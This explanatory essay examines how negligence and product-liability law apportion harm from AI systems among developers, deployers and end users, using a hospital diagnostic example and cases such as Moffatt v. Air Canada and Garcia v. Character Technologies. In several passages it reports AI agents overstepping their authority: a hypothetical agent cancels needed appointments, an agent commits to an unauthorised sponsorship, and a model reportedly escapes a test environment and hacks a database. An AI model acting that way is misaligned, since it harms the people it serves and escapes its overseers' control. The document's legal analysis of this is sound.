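# Negligence standards and the shifting of AI safety burdens onto end users

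## What do negligence and product liability ask when an AI system harms someone?

Negligence is liability for causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. It is part of tort law, the civil law under which injured people sue for compensation, and is the default rule for most accidents in the United States, with some variation between states. Product liability is a related set of rules that holds manufacturers and sellers liable for defective products. When an artificial intelligence (AI) system contributes to an injury, both may apply, and the injured person may have claims against the developer that built and trained the system, the deployer that put it to use, and the end user who worked with it directly. Laws, contracts or operating instructions often require end users to get training, check outputs and stay alert. People disagree about whether those duties prevent accidents or mostly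 change who pays for them.

In a hypothetical case, a hospital buys a diagnostic model from a developer to read chest scans and mark the ones that need a closer look. The model marks one patient's scan as clear, and the radiologist, who has forty more to read, agrees. Fourteen months later, a second scan shows a large tumour, and a small one is visible in the same place on the first scan. The extra treatment and lost earnings come to $100,000. The hospital is the deployer, and the radiologist is the end user. The patient is a third party who neither bought nor used the system and probably did not know it existed.

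### The elements of negligence

To win a negligence claim, the patient must show that, more likely than not, the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, the breach was the factual and proximate cause of her harm, and the law compensates that kind of harm. She must show this separately for each party she sues.

Duty is usually easy to establish. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a person or company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. The radiologist owes it to the patient under her care. The hospital is liable for its employees' negligence at work, and it also has its own duties in choosing and maintaining equipment. The developer has never dealt with the patient, but American courts began to drop the requirement of a contract between maker and victim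 in 1916, and a patient whose scan the model reads is a clearly foreseeable victim.

Breach is harder, because the standard of care (the level of care a court demands) differs between the parties. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), the legal scholar Bryan Choi distinguishes professional custom from reasonable care. Courts judge doctors by the customs of their profession, so the radiologist meets the standard if competent colleagues would also have accepted the model's "clear" result. Most other defendants must take reasonable care, and an entire industry can fail to do so. Under that standard, a developer cannot plead ignorance of a common testing technique, though it need not have adopted the latest research. The hospital may have breached its duty if it started using the model without checking how well it worked on its own machines and patients.

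Judge Learned Hand (1947) gave the best-known account of what makes care reasonable in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor, drifted against a tanker, and sank after the tanker's propeller made a hole in her hull. Her attendant had been ashore for twenty-one hours. Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of preventing it (B). A defendant who leaves out a precaution is negligent if B is less than P times L.

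Suppose that testing the model on the hospital's own scans costs 30,000 dollars and would remove a 40 percent chance of one 100,000-dollar injury. P times L is 40,000 dollars, more than the cost of the test, so a hospital that skips it is negligent. If the test would only cut the chance from 40 percent to 20, it would reduce the expected harm by 20,000 dollars, less than the test costs. The hospital may then reasonably skip it, and if the injury happens, the patient bears the loss. Lawyers and economists call such an injury residual harm, meaning harm that still occurs after everyone has taken the care the law requires.

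Juries seldom have such numbers, and Hand used the algebra only to make the idea clearer. He also saw a limit to how much watching an owner could expect of one person, writing that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". He held only that the bargee should have been aboard during daylight working hours, in a crowded wartime harbour.

The same case illustrates factual causation, the question of whether the harm would have happened anyway. A tug's crew had retied the barges before they broke away, and Hand thought the crew would have ignored any protest from the bargee, so the bargee's absence did not cause the breakaway. It did cause the sinking, because a bargee on board would have found the leak and called over the tugs, which had pumps. Similarly, a human supervisor's inattention counts only for the harm that attention would have prevented. The radiologist's haste matters only if a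 careful reader would have seen the tumour and earlier treatment would have helped, and the hospital's failure to test matters only if a test would have exposed the weakness. Choi expects developers to argue that no further safety measure would have prevented the injury, which may be difficult to refute when nobody fully understands how the model works.

Proximate cause excludes harm that is too remote or unforeseeable. The radiologist's mistake led directly to the missed treatment, and a hospital can easily foresee that busy staff will rely on the tool it gives them. The developer can more plausibly argue that the radiologist's error broke the chain of causation. Choi treats that argument as unsettled, though it looks weak where the developer sold the model so that doctors would rely on it. He gives even less credit to the argument that the model is an independent actor whose unpredictable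 behaviour relieves its developer of liability.

The last requirement is an injury. The growth of a tumour is bodily harm, and the resulting bills and lost wages count too. If a colleague had caught the error the same afternoon, the patient would have had no claim against anyone, however careless the developer had been.

A real case resembles the example, although it involved ordinary screening software. Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went to a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, in 2015 because a congenital heart defect had killed his father. Staff ran tests and sent the data to HeartWise, the screening programme's developer, whose software reported his heart ultrasound as normal. He died weeks later of another congenital heart condition. His widow lost her negligence claim against HeartWise in the Alabama Supreme Court (*Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, 2023). HeartWise's licence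 left the clinic with "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care".

Some commentators treat that clause as the main basis for the decision. *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, presents the case as an example of a contractual defence. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) attributes the result to the licence and to the developer's not being a healthcare provider under state law. The opinion is narrower than either account suggests. The justices accepted that HeartWise was responsible for entering data correctly and for the accuracy of its software's protocols. But the widow had alleged neither mistake, and she had neither pleaded negligent design nor offered expert evidence of it. Her own cardiologist blamed the clinic for putting a 29-year-old man through a programme designed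 for people in their fifties. A plaintiff who pleaded and proved that a protocol was faulty might do better. The court also revived the widow's negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors on procedural grounds, and it revived a fraud claim against HeartWise over its description of the programme.

### Defective products

The jury in a negligence case judges what someone did, while in a product liability case it judges, at least in principle, the product itself. The modern product rule dates from 1965, when the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published section 402A of its summary of the law, the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. Most states later adopted the section. Under its text, reprinted in CALI's casebook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a commercial seller is strictly liable for a defective and unreasonably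 dangerous product, meaning that it is liable even if it "exercised all possible care". The rule applies to sellers, and courts generally treat hospitals and doctors as service providers, so the patient in the example could normally bring a product claim only against the developer.

The Institute's *Restatement (Third)* of 1998 divides defects into three types:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design. If a file became corrupted before delivery and the hospital's copy of the model behaved differently from every other copy, that would qualify.
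- A design defect is a foreseeable danger that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced. The developer might have trained the model almost entirely on images from new scanners when it could cheaply have added images from old ones.
- A failure to warn is the lack of reasonable instructions or warnings. The developer might have known that the model misses small tumours near the diaphragm and kept quiet about it. (How far a warning can excuse a design that the developer could have made safer is a separate question.)

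Courts use two main tests to decide whether a design is defective. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user with ordinary knowledge would expect. This test is easier to apply to a collapsing ladder than to a diagnostic model, because few jurors know how many tumours such a model should be expected to miss. Under the risk-utility test, the court weighs the danger of the design against the cost and drawbacks of a safer one. The developer could answer that a more sensitive setting would have caught this tumour but sent hundreds of healthy people for biopsies. Clune (2024), in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations*, reports that about half the states have dropped or restricted the older consumer-expectations test in favour of risk-utility. But Pennsylvania courts follow *Tincher v. Omega Flex* (2014), in which the state's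 highest court declined to adopt the 1998 text and allowed plaintiffs to use either test.

The risk-utility test is close to the Hand formula, so much of "strict" liability is less strict than its name suggests. Choi writes that reasonableness now governs most of product liability, and van der Merwe and colleagues call it a mix of standards that varies from state to state. Manufacturing defects are the clear exception. The difference between negligence and fully strict liability matters most for residual harm. Suppose the developer had been the one to omit the earlier precaution, which cost 30,000 dollars and reduced expected harm by 20,000 dollars. The patient would bear the loss under negligence, while the developer would pay under fully strict liability.

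AI errors don't fit these categories well. A model can misread a scan without departing from its design, and one wrong answer does not prove the design is bad, since every diagnostic tool makes some mistakes. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007), excerpted by CALI, the Texas Supreme Court declined to accept a malfunction alone as enough proof of a defect. Mello and Guha also found, in a study of 51 decisions on physical injuries involving software, that plaintiffs tended to fail when they could point to the error but not to the specific flaw that caused it. A patient with no access to the training data will rarely be able to identify that flaw.

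She may also have to establish that the model is a product at all. Courts have often treated standalone software as a service, which would leave her with only a negligence claim, but that may be changing. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) reports that in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over the suicide of a teenage chatbot user, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a strict-liability design claim and rejected the company's blanket argument that software falls outside product law. Accounts differ on how far the ruling went. An article in the National Law Review reports that the judge found the chatbot to be a product for claims about its design features, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* treats the question as still open when the parties settled. A ruling at that stage decides only whether a claim may go forward,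 so it would not bind other courts. OpenAI, facing similar suits in California, has called ChatGPT a "software based service".

### Dividing the loss

In *Carroll Towing*, the barge's owner could recover a third of the sinking damages from each of two other companies but had to bear the remaining third itself, because maritime courts then divided such losses equally among everyone at fault. Most American juries now assign each party a percentage of the fault instead, under the rule of comparative fault.

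Suppose the jury in the hospital case awards the patient $100,000 and assigns 50 percent of the fault to the developer, 30 percent to the hospital and 20 percent to the radiologist, whose share is not attributed to the hospital because she is an independent contractor. If each party owes only its own share (several liability), they owe $50,000, $30,000 and $20,000. If the developer is bankrupt and cannot pay, the patient collects only $50,000. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full $100,000 from any one of them. She would probably choose the hospital, which could then try to recover $50,000 from the developer and $20,000 from the radiologist. This rule shifts the risk that the developer cannot pay from the patient to the other defendants. States differ on which rule they use, and many combine them. California keeps joint liability for economic losses such as medical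 bills but not for pain and suffering.

If the developer wins dismissal before trial, as HeartWise did on negligence, the remaining shares of 30 and 20 percent may scale up to 60 and 40 percent, so that the hospital and radiologist cover the full loss. Some states still let the jury assign a share to an absent party, and the patient may not recover that share.

The injured person's own carelessness can also reduce or bar her recovery. Suppose the patient ignored a letter calling her back for a routine follow-up, and the jury assigns her 20 percent of the fault. In most states she recovers 80,000 of her 100,000 dollars in damages. She recovers nothing from a negligent defendant in Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and, for most claims, the District of Columbia, which still follow the old rule of contributory negligence. Most other states bar a plaintiff only when her share of the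 fault reaches half or exceeds it, depending on the state, while California and New York reduce the award but never bar it.

The effect of a duty on the end user therefore depends on who is hurt. When the user is the victim, as a driver may be, breaching that duty reduces the user's compensation, sometimes to zero. When the victim is a third party, the breach lets the other defendants share the damages with the user. In American medicine that user is usually the doctor. AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) describes malpractice law as generally placing negligence on physicians, with limited exposure for the companies that sell the software. Juries may also blame the nearest person for more than that person could control, a pattern the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the moral crumple zone. Whether they do is a question for experiments as much as for legal doctrine.

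No authoritative text yet settles how to divide responsibility along this supply chain. The American Law Institute's project *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* addresses the subject, but only for physical harm. On the project's page, its lead drafter, Mark Geistfeld, explains that there were too few cases to restate and lists this division of responsibility among the hard questions. The project was still in draft in May 2026, when Geistfeld discussed it in Ballard Spahr's *Today's Podcast Episode* (2026).

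Negligence law doesn't require a court to choose between the parties. It can independently find the radiologist careless for not looking and the developer careless for shipping a model with a flaw that was cheap to fix. But the percentages of fault must total 100, so a larger share for the radiologist means a smaller one for someone else. A developer that can count on trained, vigilant doctors to catch its model's errors can also argue that the probability of harm (P) was small and that the fix wasn't worth its cost. This leaves open whether each duty placed on the user adds to the developer's duty or replaces it.

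## What does reasonable care require of users, deployers and developers?

Reasonable care depends on what a party could find out and what it could change. A radiologist using an AI model can look at a scan again, and the hospital can test the model before buying it, but only the developer can retrain it. Because courts have decided few cases about these choices, much of the debate consists of legal scholars extending older rules to AI.

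### End users

Early scholarship on AI and tort law focused on driverless cars, which have no human driver who could be negligent. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, instead examines tools that advise human decision-makers. Doctors, financial advisers and drivers owed a duty of care before these tools existed, and he thinks they should still owe it. He argues that if manufacturers took over the liability, professionals could escape their duties by "buying a fancier computer". He is mainly concerned with redress for the injured person rather than with preventing accidents.

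He still expects the duty to work badly, for four reasons. Users often cannot foresee AI errors, and their attention is limited. AI also brings new security weaknesses into decisions that used to involve no software, and its errors may harm some groups more than others.

The foreseeability problem is less serious when users can check the output, as lawyers usually can. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal case in New York, lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts that the judge found they had abandoned their gatekeeping role by filing the fake cases and then defending them after others questioned whether they existed. The ruling concerned professional sanctions rather than negligence, but the Hand formula would also weigh against the lawyers, because looking up a citation takes a few minutes and a false one can badly damage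 a client's case.

A doctor may be unable to check a model's output. Selbst separates AI that copies a human ability, such as recognising a bus, from AI that finds patterns people cannot see. Suppose the hospital's model, instead of marking visible tumours, predicted from faint textures in the scan which patients would develop cancer within two years. If it rated a patient as low-risk, the radiologist could not tell from the scan whether the rating was right. She would have to accept or reject it "almost as an article of faith".

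A court can then judge only the radiologist's decision to use the tool. If the tool makes fewer mistakes than doctors do, that decision was probably reasonable, and the court can't call her careless for missing an error that no human could detect without making her strictly liable. The patient would have no negligence claim against her, even though a similar mistake by an unaided doctor might have been malpractice. The radiologist in the original example is closer to the lawyer. The tumour was visible on the first scan, so she could have checked, but she had forty more scans to read.

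Better explanations of a model's output would help with some errors. Selbst describes a model, studied by the computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues, that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. The pattern was real, probably because asthmatics noticed their symptoms early and got emergency treatment, but using it to decide who needed treatment would have been dangerous. The researchers caught the problem because they had built the model so that people could inspect the relationships it relied on. A doctor who could see that asthma had lowered a patient's risk score, and followed the score anyway, might well be negligent. If the model had linked pneumonia to skin cancer instead, the doctor would not have known whether to believe it.

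Users may also learn a tool's weaknesses through experience. Clinicians at Duke's hospitals developed new intuitions about a sepsis-detection system after using it. Courts could then expect other users to know what experienced ones know, which is how negligence law normally adapts to new machines. Selbst doubts that this will happen reliably with AI, because companies keep their error records secret and the same product can behave differently at each site once it has learned from local data.

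Limited attention creates a different problem, because the user could in principle have caught the error. Some partly automated cars drive themselves until they meet trouble, then hand control back to a person who may have stopped concentrating. Some prescribing systems issue so many warnings about drug interactions that doctors start to ignore them. A court could demand extraordinary alertness from anyone who uses such a system, or only what an average driver or doctor can manage. Selbst expects the stricter rule to discourage people from using the technology and the gentler one to leave more victims without compensation. Negligence law has always punished the momentary lapses that everyone has now and then, but he worries that with these systems such lapses could become the main cause of accidents. Experiments on supervision can show how much alertness is realistic, but they can't determine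 who should pay for the harm when a user's attention lapses.

Users have even less control over security weaknesses. Researchers have made an AI system change its reading of a mole from malignant to benign, or the reverse, by altering the image too slightly for a person to notice. It is unsettled whether doctors should have to investigate such tampering, but the hospital's IT department and the developer seem much better placed to do it.

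An AI tool can reduce errors for everyone but help some groups much less than others. Suppose that 1,000 women and 1,000 men have the same disease. Doctors working alone miss it in 200 of the women and 150 of the men. With an AI tool, they miss it in 190 women and 60 men. The tool is safer for both groups, so a doctor who uses it acts reasonably. But nearly as many women as before go undiagnosed, and those who could once have sued a careless doctor may now have no claim because the doctor reasonably followed the tool. This example builds on a hypothetical by Selbst, who assumes that the doctor doesn't know about the difference, perhaps because the manufacturer tested only overall accuracy. He sees no duty in negligence law to spread a technology's benefits fairly.

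His argument is strongest for claims against users. The women in this example might still ask why the developer never tested the tool separately on women, or why the hospital never asked for the results. If users can't catch certain errors, someone else has to take the care needed to prevent them.

### Deployers

Hospitals already owe patients duties that don't depend on any one doctor's mistake. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court listed four: to keep facilities and equipment safe and adequate, to select competent doctors, to oversee everyone who practises medicine there, and to adopt and enforce adequate rules. Not every state recognises all four, but they translate fairly directly to AI.

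A careful hospital would ask the developer for error rates on patients and scanners like its own before choosing a model. It would also test the model on its own scans, which the Hand formula justifies, as explained earlier. It would teach radiologists which kinds of tumour the model tends to miss and give them enough time to look for those tumours. It would keep checking the error rate after installation, because a new scanner or software update can change it. Suppose having a second doctor reread a sample of "clear" scans costs $24,000 a year and prevents one $100,000 injury every three years. The rereading prevents an average of about $33,000 of harm a year, which is more than it costs, so a hospital that skips it is negligent.

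A hospital that trains its staff still has other duties. If it sent every radiologist on a course but never tested the model, it has left out a precaution worth its cost. If it also schedules too many scans for anyone to check properly, an instruction to check them all is weak evidence of care. A statute can make the training duty more definite. An earlier article in Lawfare explains that legislators can define violations that count in themselves as proof of unreasonable conduct, a doctrine called negligence per se. Where that doctrine applies to a training law, a patient would not have to show that a reasonable hospital would have trained its staff, but she would still have to show that the lack of training caused her injury.

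Deployers take on more responsibility when they modify a model. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives the example of a university that obtains a copy of a general-purpose model and trains it further to diagnose rare diseases. If the university does this carelessly and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis, it may properly be liable. Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would automatically hold the original developer liable too, unless the developer had reason to suspect that the university would be careless.

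The best-known decision on a deployer's responsibility is Canadian and concerned a few hundred dollars. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days, but it linked to a page stating the airline's actual policy, which ruled out refunds after travel. Moffatt bought his tickets and applied for the reduced fare, and Air Canada refused.

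In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and held it liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what its agents or representatives, including the chatbot, told customers. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Moffatt received 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

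Air Canada had also said that Moffatt could have found the correct policy by following the link. Rivers saw no reason a customer should know that one part of the website was more trustworthy than another. The lawyers in *Mata* had a professional duty to check their sources, but a passenger asking an airline about its own fares had no such duty, even though checking would have been just as easy. How far a company can rely on users to check its system's output therefore depends on who they are and what they have reason to suspect.

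Other courts need not follow the decision, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so Rivers never had to say how much testing would have been enough. American courts are also reluctant to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases. Ramakrishnan explains that a plaintiff generally needs a contract, an invitation to rely on the information or some other special relationship with the defendant. An airline's customer could probably show one of these, but a stranger who lost money because of someone else's chatbot often could not.

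### Developers

Modern AI models are hard to judge line by line, because developers do not write most of their behaviour directly. *AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) therefore examines the work of making them. Training runs automatically, but developers choose the learning algorithm and its initial settings, collect and clean the training data, and test the result. The data may be incorrect, insufficient or illegitimate. In the hospital example, someone may have labelled tumours as healthy tissue, or the data may have included too few scans from old machines. A jury could find either failure careless if a reasonable developer would have noticed it and could have fixed it at modest cost.

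Developers may also be negligent in how they test and release a model. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a shop that uses an AI system to identify and detain suspected shoplifters, when the system's developer never properly tested it for wrongful detentions. He also mentions developers who poorly protect a dangerous model against theft, give it to an untrustworthy customer, or cause harm while using it internally before any sale. Developers also make many choices about how a working model should behave. For example, they have substantial, though imperfect, control over how freely a chatbot answers questions about safe and unsafe doses of a medicine. A cautious setting may protect someone who intends self-harm, but it also withholds useful information from many other people.

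Scholars disagree about who should set the standard for such choices. Under the malpractice model, courts would judge developers by professional custom, as they already judge doctors. Even a minority school of thought can count as acceptable practice. Choi stresses that this standard is neither higher nor lower than ordinary care. In his account, it suits work that involves uncertain judgment, often turns out badly even when done well, and provides a service society can't do without. Education and prestige alone don't make an occupation a profession in this sense.

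He doubts that AI development meets those conditions yet. Conventional software is so complex and varied that experts may never agree on how to write it safely. AI developers, however, reuse many of the same methods and can measure errors more easily, so they may come to agree on baseline practices. He also wrote in 2024 that AI had not become essential to society. He compares it to early aviation, which the American Law Institute classed as ultrahazardous in 1938, partly because flying was not yet a common or essential means of transport. He concludes that courts should hold AI developers strictly liable for now. Later they should apply ordinary reasonable care where experts agree on a baseline, and the malpractice standard where the work still depends on judgment.

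The part of this argument about essential services soon became outdated. By 2026, Ramakrishnan was describing general-purpose models being used as programmers, research assistants and customer-service representatives. If courts moved to the malpractice standard, custom would protect both defendants against the patient in the hospital example. The radiologist could argue that competent colleagues also trusted such models, and the developer could argue that its competitors tested theirs no more thoroughly.

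Ramakrishnan would make ordinary negligence the main liability regime for foundation models, the general-purpose models that underlie today's chatbots and agents. He objects to broad strict liability because a developer would pay for every harm its model helped to cause while capturing only part of the benefit. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner then steals from a cryptocurrency wallet. Strict liability for misuse would make the developer pay for the theft, a result he thinks almost no court would accept. Companies facing such liability might withhold useful features or avoid customers who are more likely to be harmed. Under negligence, a court can instead ask whether the developer took reasonable precautions given the feature's benefits. Negligence also covers harm from models that nobody sold, such as those a company uses only internally, which product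 liability may not cover.

He admits that existing negligence law has gaps. If a carelessly built sales agent defrauds a customer, or a chatbot distresses a child with sexual conversation, the developer may owe no duty because the harm is only financial or emotional. He proposes a duty to take care not to release systems whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts if a person committed them. He would also let a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction, without expert evidence of what the developer did wrong.

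That second change would help with the problem Mello and Guha found in software cases, where plaintiffs could show the error but not the flaw behind it. It would help less in the hospital case. Ramakrishnan has in mind failures such as a chatbot encouraging a child to commit suicide or giving plainly false medical information. He resists automatic liability for a plausible but wrong diagnosis, and a model's failure to detect one small tumour would probably count as one. The patient would still have to prove what a reasonable developer would have done differently.

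Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, proposes to replace that inquiry with a statistical comparison. He would treat an algorithm as negligent if it causes injuries more often than the combined rate for everyone, human and AI, who does the same kind of activity. Suppose that people and two companies' automated fleets drive a billion miles in a state in one year:

| | Miles driven (millions) | Injuries | Injuries per million miles |
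|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 900 | 1,800 | 2.00 |
| Fleet A | 80 | 80 | 1.00 |
| Fleet B | 20 | 60 | 3.00 |
| All drivers | 1,000 | 1,940 | 1.94 |

Fleet A's injury rate is below the combined rate of 1.94 per million miles, so its company owes nothing for the 80 injuries. Fleet B's rate is above it, so its company pays for all 60. The benchmark tightens as AI improves and spreads. Suppose some years later people drive 400 million miles at the old rate of 2.0, Fleet A drives 500 million at 1.0, and a new Fleet C drives 100 million at 1.5. Together they cause 1,450 injuries in a billion miles, a combined rate of 1.45. Fleet C now fails, although it is safer than human drivers and would have passed in the earlier year.

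This would spare juries from looking inside a model and discourage companies from releasing systems that make an activity more dangerous. But it would disadvantage people injured by a safer-than-average system. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI* (2024), the interviewer asked whether a company would escape liability even if its car malfunctioned and killed someone. Diamantis said it would, as long as the system caused fewer accidents than the baseline.

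Under Diamantis's test, a company can therefore escape liability for an omission that would be negligent under the Hand formula. If the company behind Fleet A could have prevented a $1 million injury by spending $50,000 on a known fault, a court using the formula would find it negligent. Under his test, the company could leave the fault unrepaired and pay nothing. Small differences near the threshold also have large effects, since a company whose fleet has a rate of 1.93 in the first year owes nothing, while one with a rate of 1.95 pays for every injury.

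The test is harder to apply when a person supervises the system. Suppose a driving system would cause ten injuries per million miles on its own, and alert drivers prevent nine of them. If a court measures the system and its driver together, the rate is one per million, and the developer passes without having fixed anything. If the court attributes injuries to the drivers when they fail to intervene, the developer may pass even when drivers stop paying attention. Courts using a statistical standard need a rule for separating the system's safety from its users' vigilance, or the users' effort will count in the developer's favour.

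### Harm by an unexpected route

Agents are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, choosing their own tools and intermediate goals. Their developers and users may expect mistakes without knowing which ones will occur. Suppose a hospital tells an agent to shorten its waiting list, and the agent cancels follow-up appointments, including one for a patient whose cancer has returned. Whether a court finds the harm foreseeable may depend on how specifically it frames the question. Perhaps no one foresaw this particular shortcut, but an agent with the power to cancel appointments could obviously cancel the wrong ones.

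Courts ordinarily ask something closer to the broader question. Selbst points out that the victim and the general kind of harm must be foreseeable, but the exact manner of the accident need not be. His example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. One of its moves was so strange that an expert took it for a mistake, but the program was still playing Go. Similarly, a diagnostic tool may fail for reasons nobody understands, but the result is a misdiagnosis, which is the harm one would expect. He contrasts this with the law professor Ryan Calo's hypothetical hybrid car, which learns that it runs more efficiently with a full battery, starts its petrol engine overnight in the garage and poisons the household with carbon monoxide. In 2020 Selbst thought such unexpected kinds of harm were unrealistic for single-purpose tools, though he expected them to become a problem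 if AI became more general and autonomous.

Ramakrishnan reports that in 2026 an OpenAI model escaped a contained test environment and hacked another company's database. The more kinds of task a model can perform, the harder it is for its developer to list the ways it might do harm. But each reported incident makes similar ones easier to foresee, so over time it should become harder for developers to argue that they could not have foreseen the harm.

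Yao thinks foreseeability is the wrong test. If courts require that someone foresaw the specific way a system failed, many victims will get no compensation. The legal scholar Anat Lior suggests asking only whether that general kind of failure was foreseeable. Yao accepts that this can establish a duty, but it does not show how to divide the fault, because the developer, the deployer and the user could all have foreseen that agents sometimes go wrong. California's AB 316 stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading the system's autonomy as a defence on its own.

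His alternative is to look at how the user and the system were working together when the harmful step occurred. He distinguishes three types of interaction:

- In pure tool use, the person controls each step and decides what to do with each output, as with a calculator or a search engine. The ordinary rules on defective products and warnings apply.
- In collaborative planning, the person and the system share the work. Sometimes the person sets a goal and the agent chooses the means, and then Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, for whose methods a client is usually not liable. Sometimes the person acts on the system's advice, as the lawyers in *Mata* did. The user must then question the advice, provided that the developer has disclosed its sources and uncertainty.
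- In autonomous drift, the agent's actions no longer serve any goal that the user gave it. Yao compares this to an employee on a "frolic", who has left the job to pursue private business and for whom the employer no longer answers. He would free the user from liability and place it on the developer.

One of Yao's examples comes from a *New York Times* report of March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao treats this as collaborative planning because the sponsorship, though unauthorised, was a means to the goal Heyneman had set. The developer or deployer may be liable for letting the agent make such commitments without a spending limit or a request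 for confirmation. If Heyneman had knowingly given it blanket authority to sign contracts, he would share the fault.

A court would classify a case by reading the log of instructions, actions and approvals. It would ask whether a chain of steps connected the harmful act to the user's goal, whether the user's permissions covered the act, and whether the act was serious enough to need fresh confirmation. Yao would require developers to build in that confirmation before irreversible, costly or legally important acts, to show how uncertain the system's advice is, to check during long tasks that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal, and to keep records that nobody can secretly alter. A user who switches on an autonomous mode after a specific warning bears more of the fault. But a general permission to "send replies autonomously" would not excuse a developer whose agent published false accusations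 about a stranger.

This gives courts a firmer basis for deciding cases than a debate about what anyone could have foreseen, and it limits how much responsibility a developer can transfer with one click on a consent screen. The analogies are weaker. A negligent contractor can be sued but an AI agent cannot, so the comparison better explains why the user might escape liability than why the developer should be liable instead. Likewise, an employee's frolic frees the employer from liability without making anyone else strictly liable. For drift, Yao fills this gap with strict product liability for a design defect. But many states judge designs by a test close to negligence, as discussed earlier, and a court would also have to accept that the agent is a product.

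### Is a chatbot a product?

Developers owe reasonable care whether or not a court classifies a chatbot as a product, but classifying it as one gives the victim additional claims. Courts have traditionally treated software more like the contents of a book than like a machine, although Selbst notes that they are more willing to impose liability when software inside a larger product, such as an aircraft, causes physical injury. According to Fathom, an AI policy group, many courts have recently applied negligence rules to claims about internet apps and algorithms.

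Megan Garcia brought the Florida case *Garcia v. Character Technologies* after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking with characters on the company's app. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of her claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as its lack of effective age checks, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in its conversations. Accounts of the ruling differ because of this distinction.

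The line is hard to apply to a chatbot. An age check is plainly part of the app's design and a character's opinion is expression, but a tendency to encourage a distressed user is arguably both, because it appears only in the words of the conversation but results from how the developer trained the model. Conway did not have to settle this at such an early stage.

No higher court will decide it in that case either. Ramakrishnan cites a report from January 2026 that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle *Garcia* and four related suits filed in Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York. The parents of a teenager who died by suicide filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in California in August 2025. Seven more suits against the company followed on a single day in November, and another in December concerned a man who killed his mother after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his delusions about her. Ramakrishnan,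 writing in 2026, found that no state court had clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. State courts matter most here because product liability is mainly state law, and a federal judge such as Conway can only predict how they will rule.

He is uneasy about the product label, though he thinks it may be justified on balance. It focuses on what consumers expect, although many people harmed by AI are bystanders, and it fits poorly where a developer causes harm without selling anything. Neither objection matters much for a chatbot user's family, who can plead both negligence and product liability. Under either theory, the company can answer that the user misused the system or ignored its warnings.

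## Can a manufacturer meet its duty by warning or training the user?

Many American courts once held that if a machine's danger was obvious, its maker owed the user no protection from it, not even a warning. Courts largely abandoned that rule in the 1970s, in cases about crushed hands and severed feet. Those cases are still the main precedents on whether a company may rely on users to be careful when it could have made the product safer.

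### Obvious dangers

In November 1945 Antonio Campo was helping with the harvest on his son's farm. As he emptied a crate of onions into a machine that cut off their tops, its steel rollers caught his hands, and he lost both. The rollers had no guard, and the only way to stop them was to shift a gear on a tractor about fifteen feet away.

In *Campo v. Scofield* (1950), the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, dismissed his claim against the manufacturers without a trial. Judge Fuld wrote that they only had to keep the machine free of hidden defects and concealed dangers. He reasoned that someone cut by an axe cannot sue its maker, because the axe's obvious danger is warning enough, and that the same was true of the rollers. He accepted that there might be good reasons to make manufacturers fit guards, but he left such a large change to the legislature. It had so far required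 guards only from employers, and only on certain factory machines.

The New York Court of Appeals was still applying this rule a quarter of a century later in *Meyer v. Gehl Co* (1975), a case about an injured six-year-old. Judge Fuchsberg wrote in dissent that the rule "arbitrarily closes the door" on legitimate questions of fact, and his colleagues adopted his view within a year.

In January 1969, Paul Micallef was operating a 150-foot printing press when he noticed a "hickie", a speck on the printing plate that spoils the pages. He told his foreman he would remove it, and the foreman told him to be careful. Operators usually removed hickies by holding a strip of plastic lightly against the plate while it spun, because restarting a stopped press took at least three hours. When Micallef did this, the press pulled in the plastic and his hand, and he could not reach the shut-off button.

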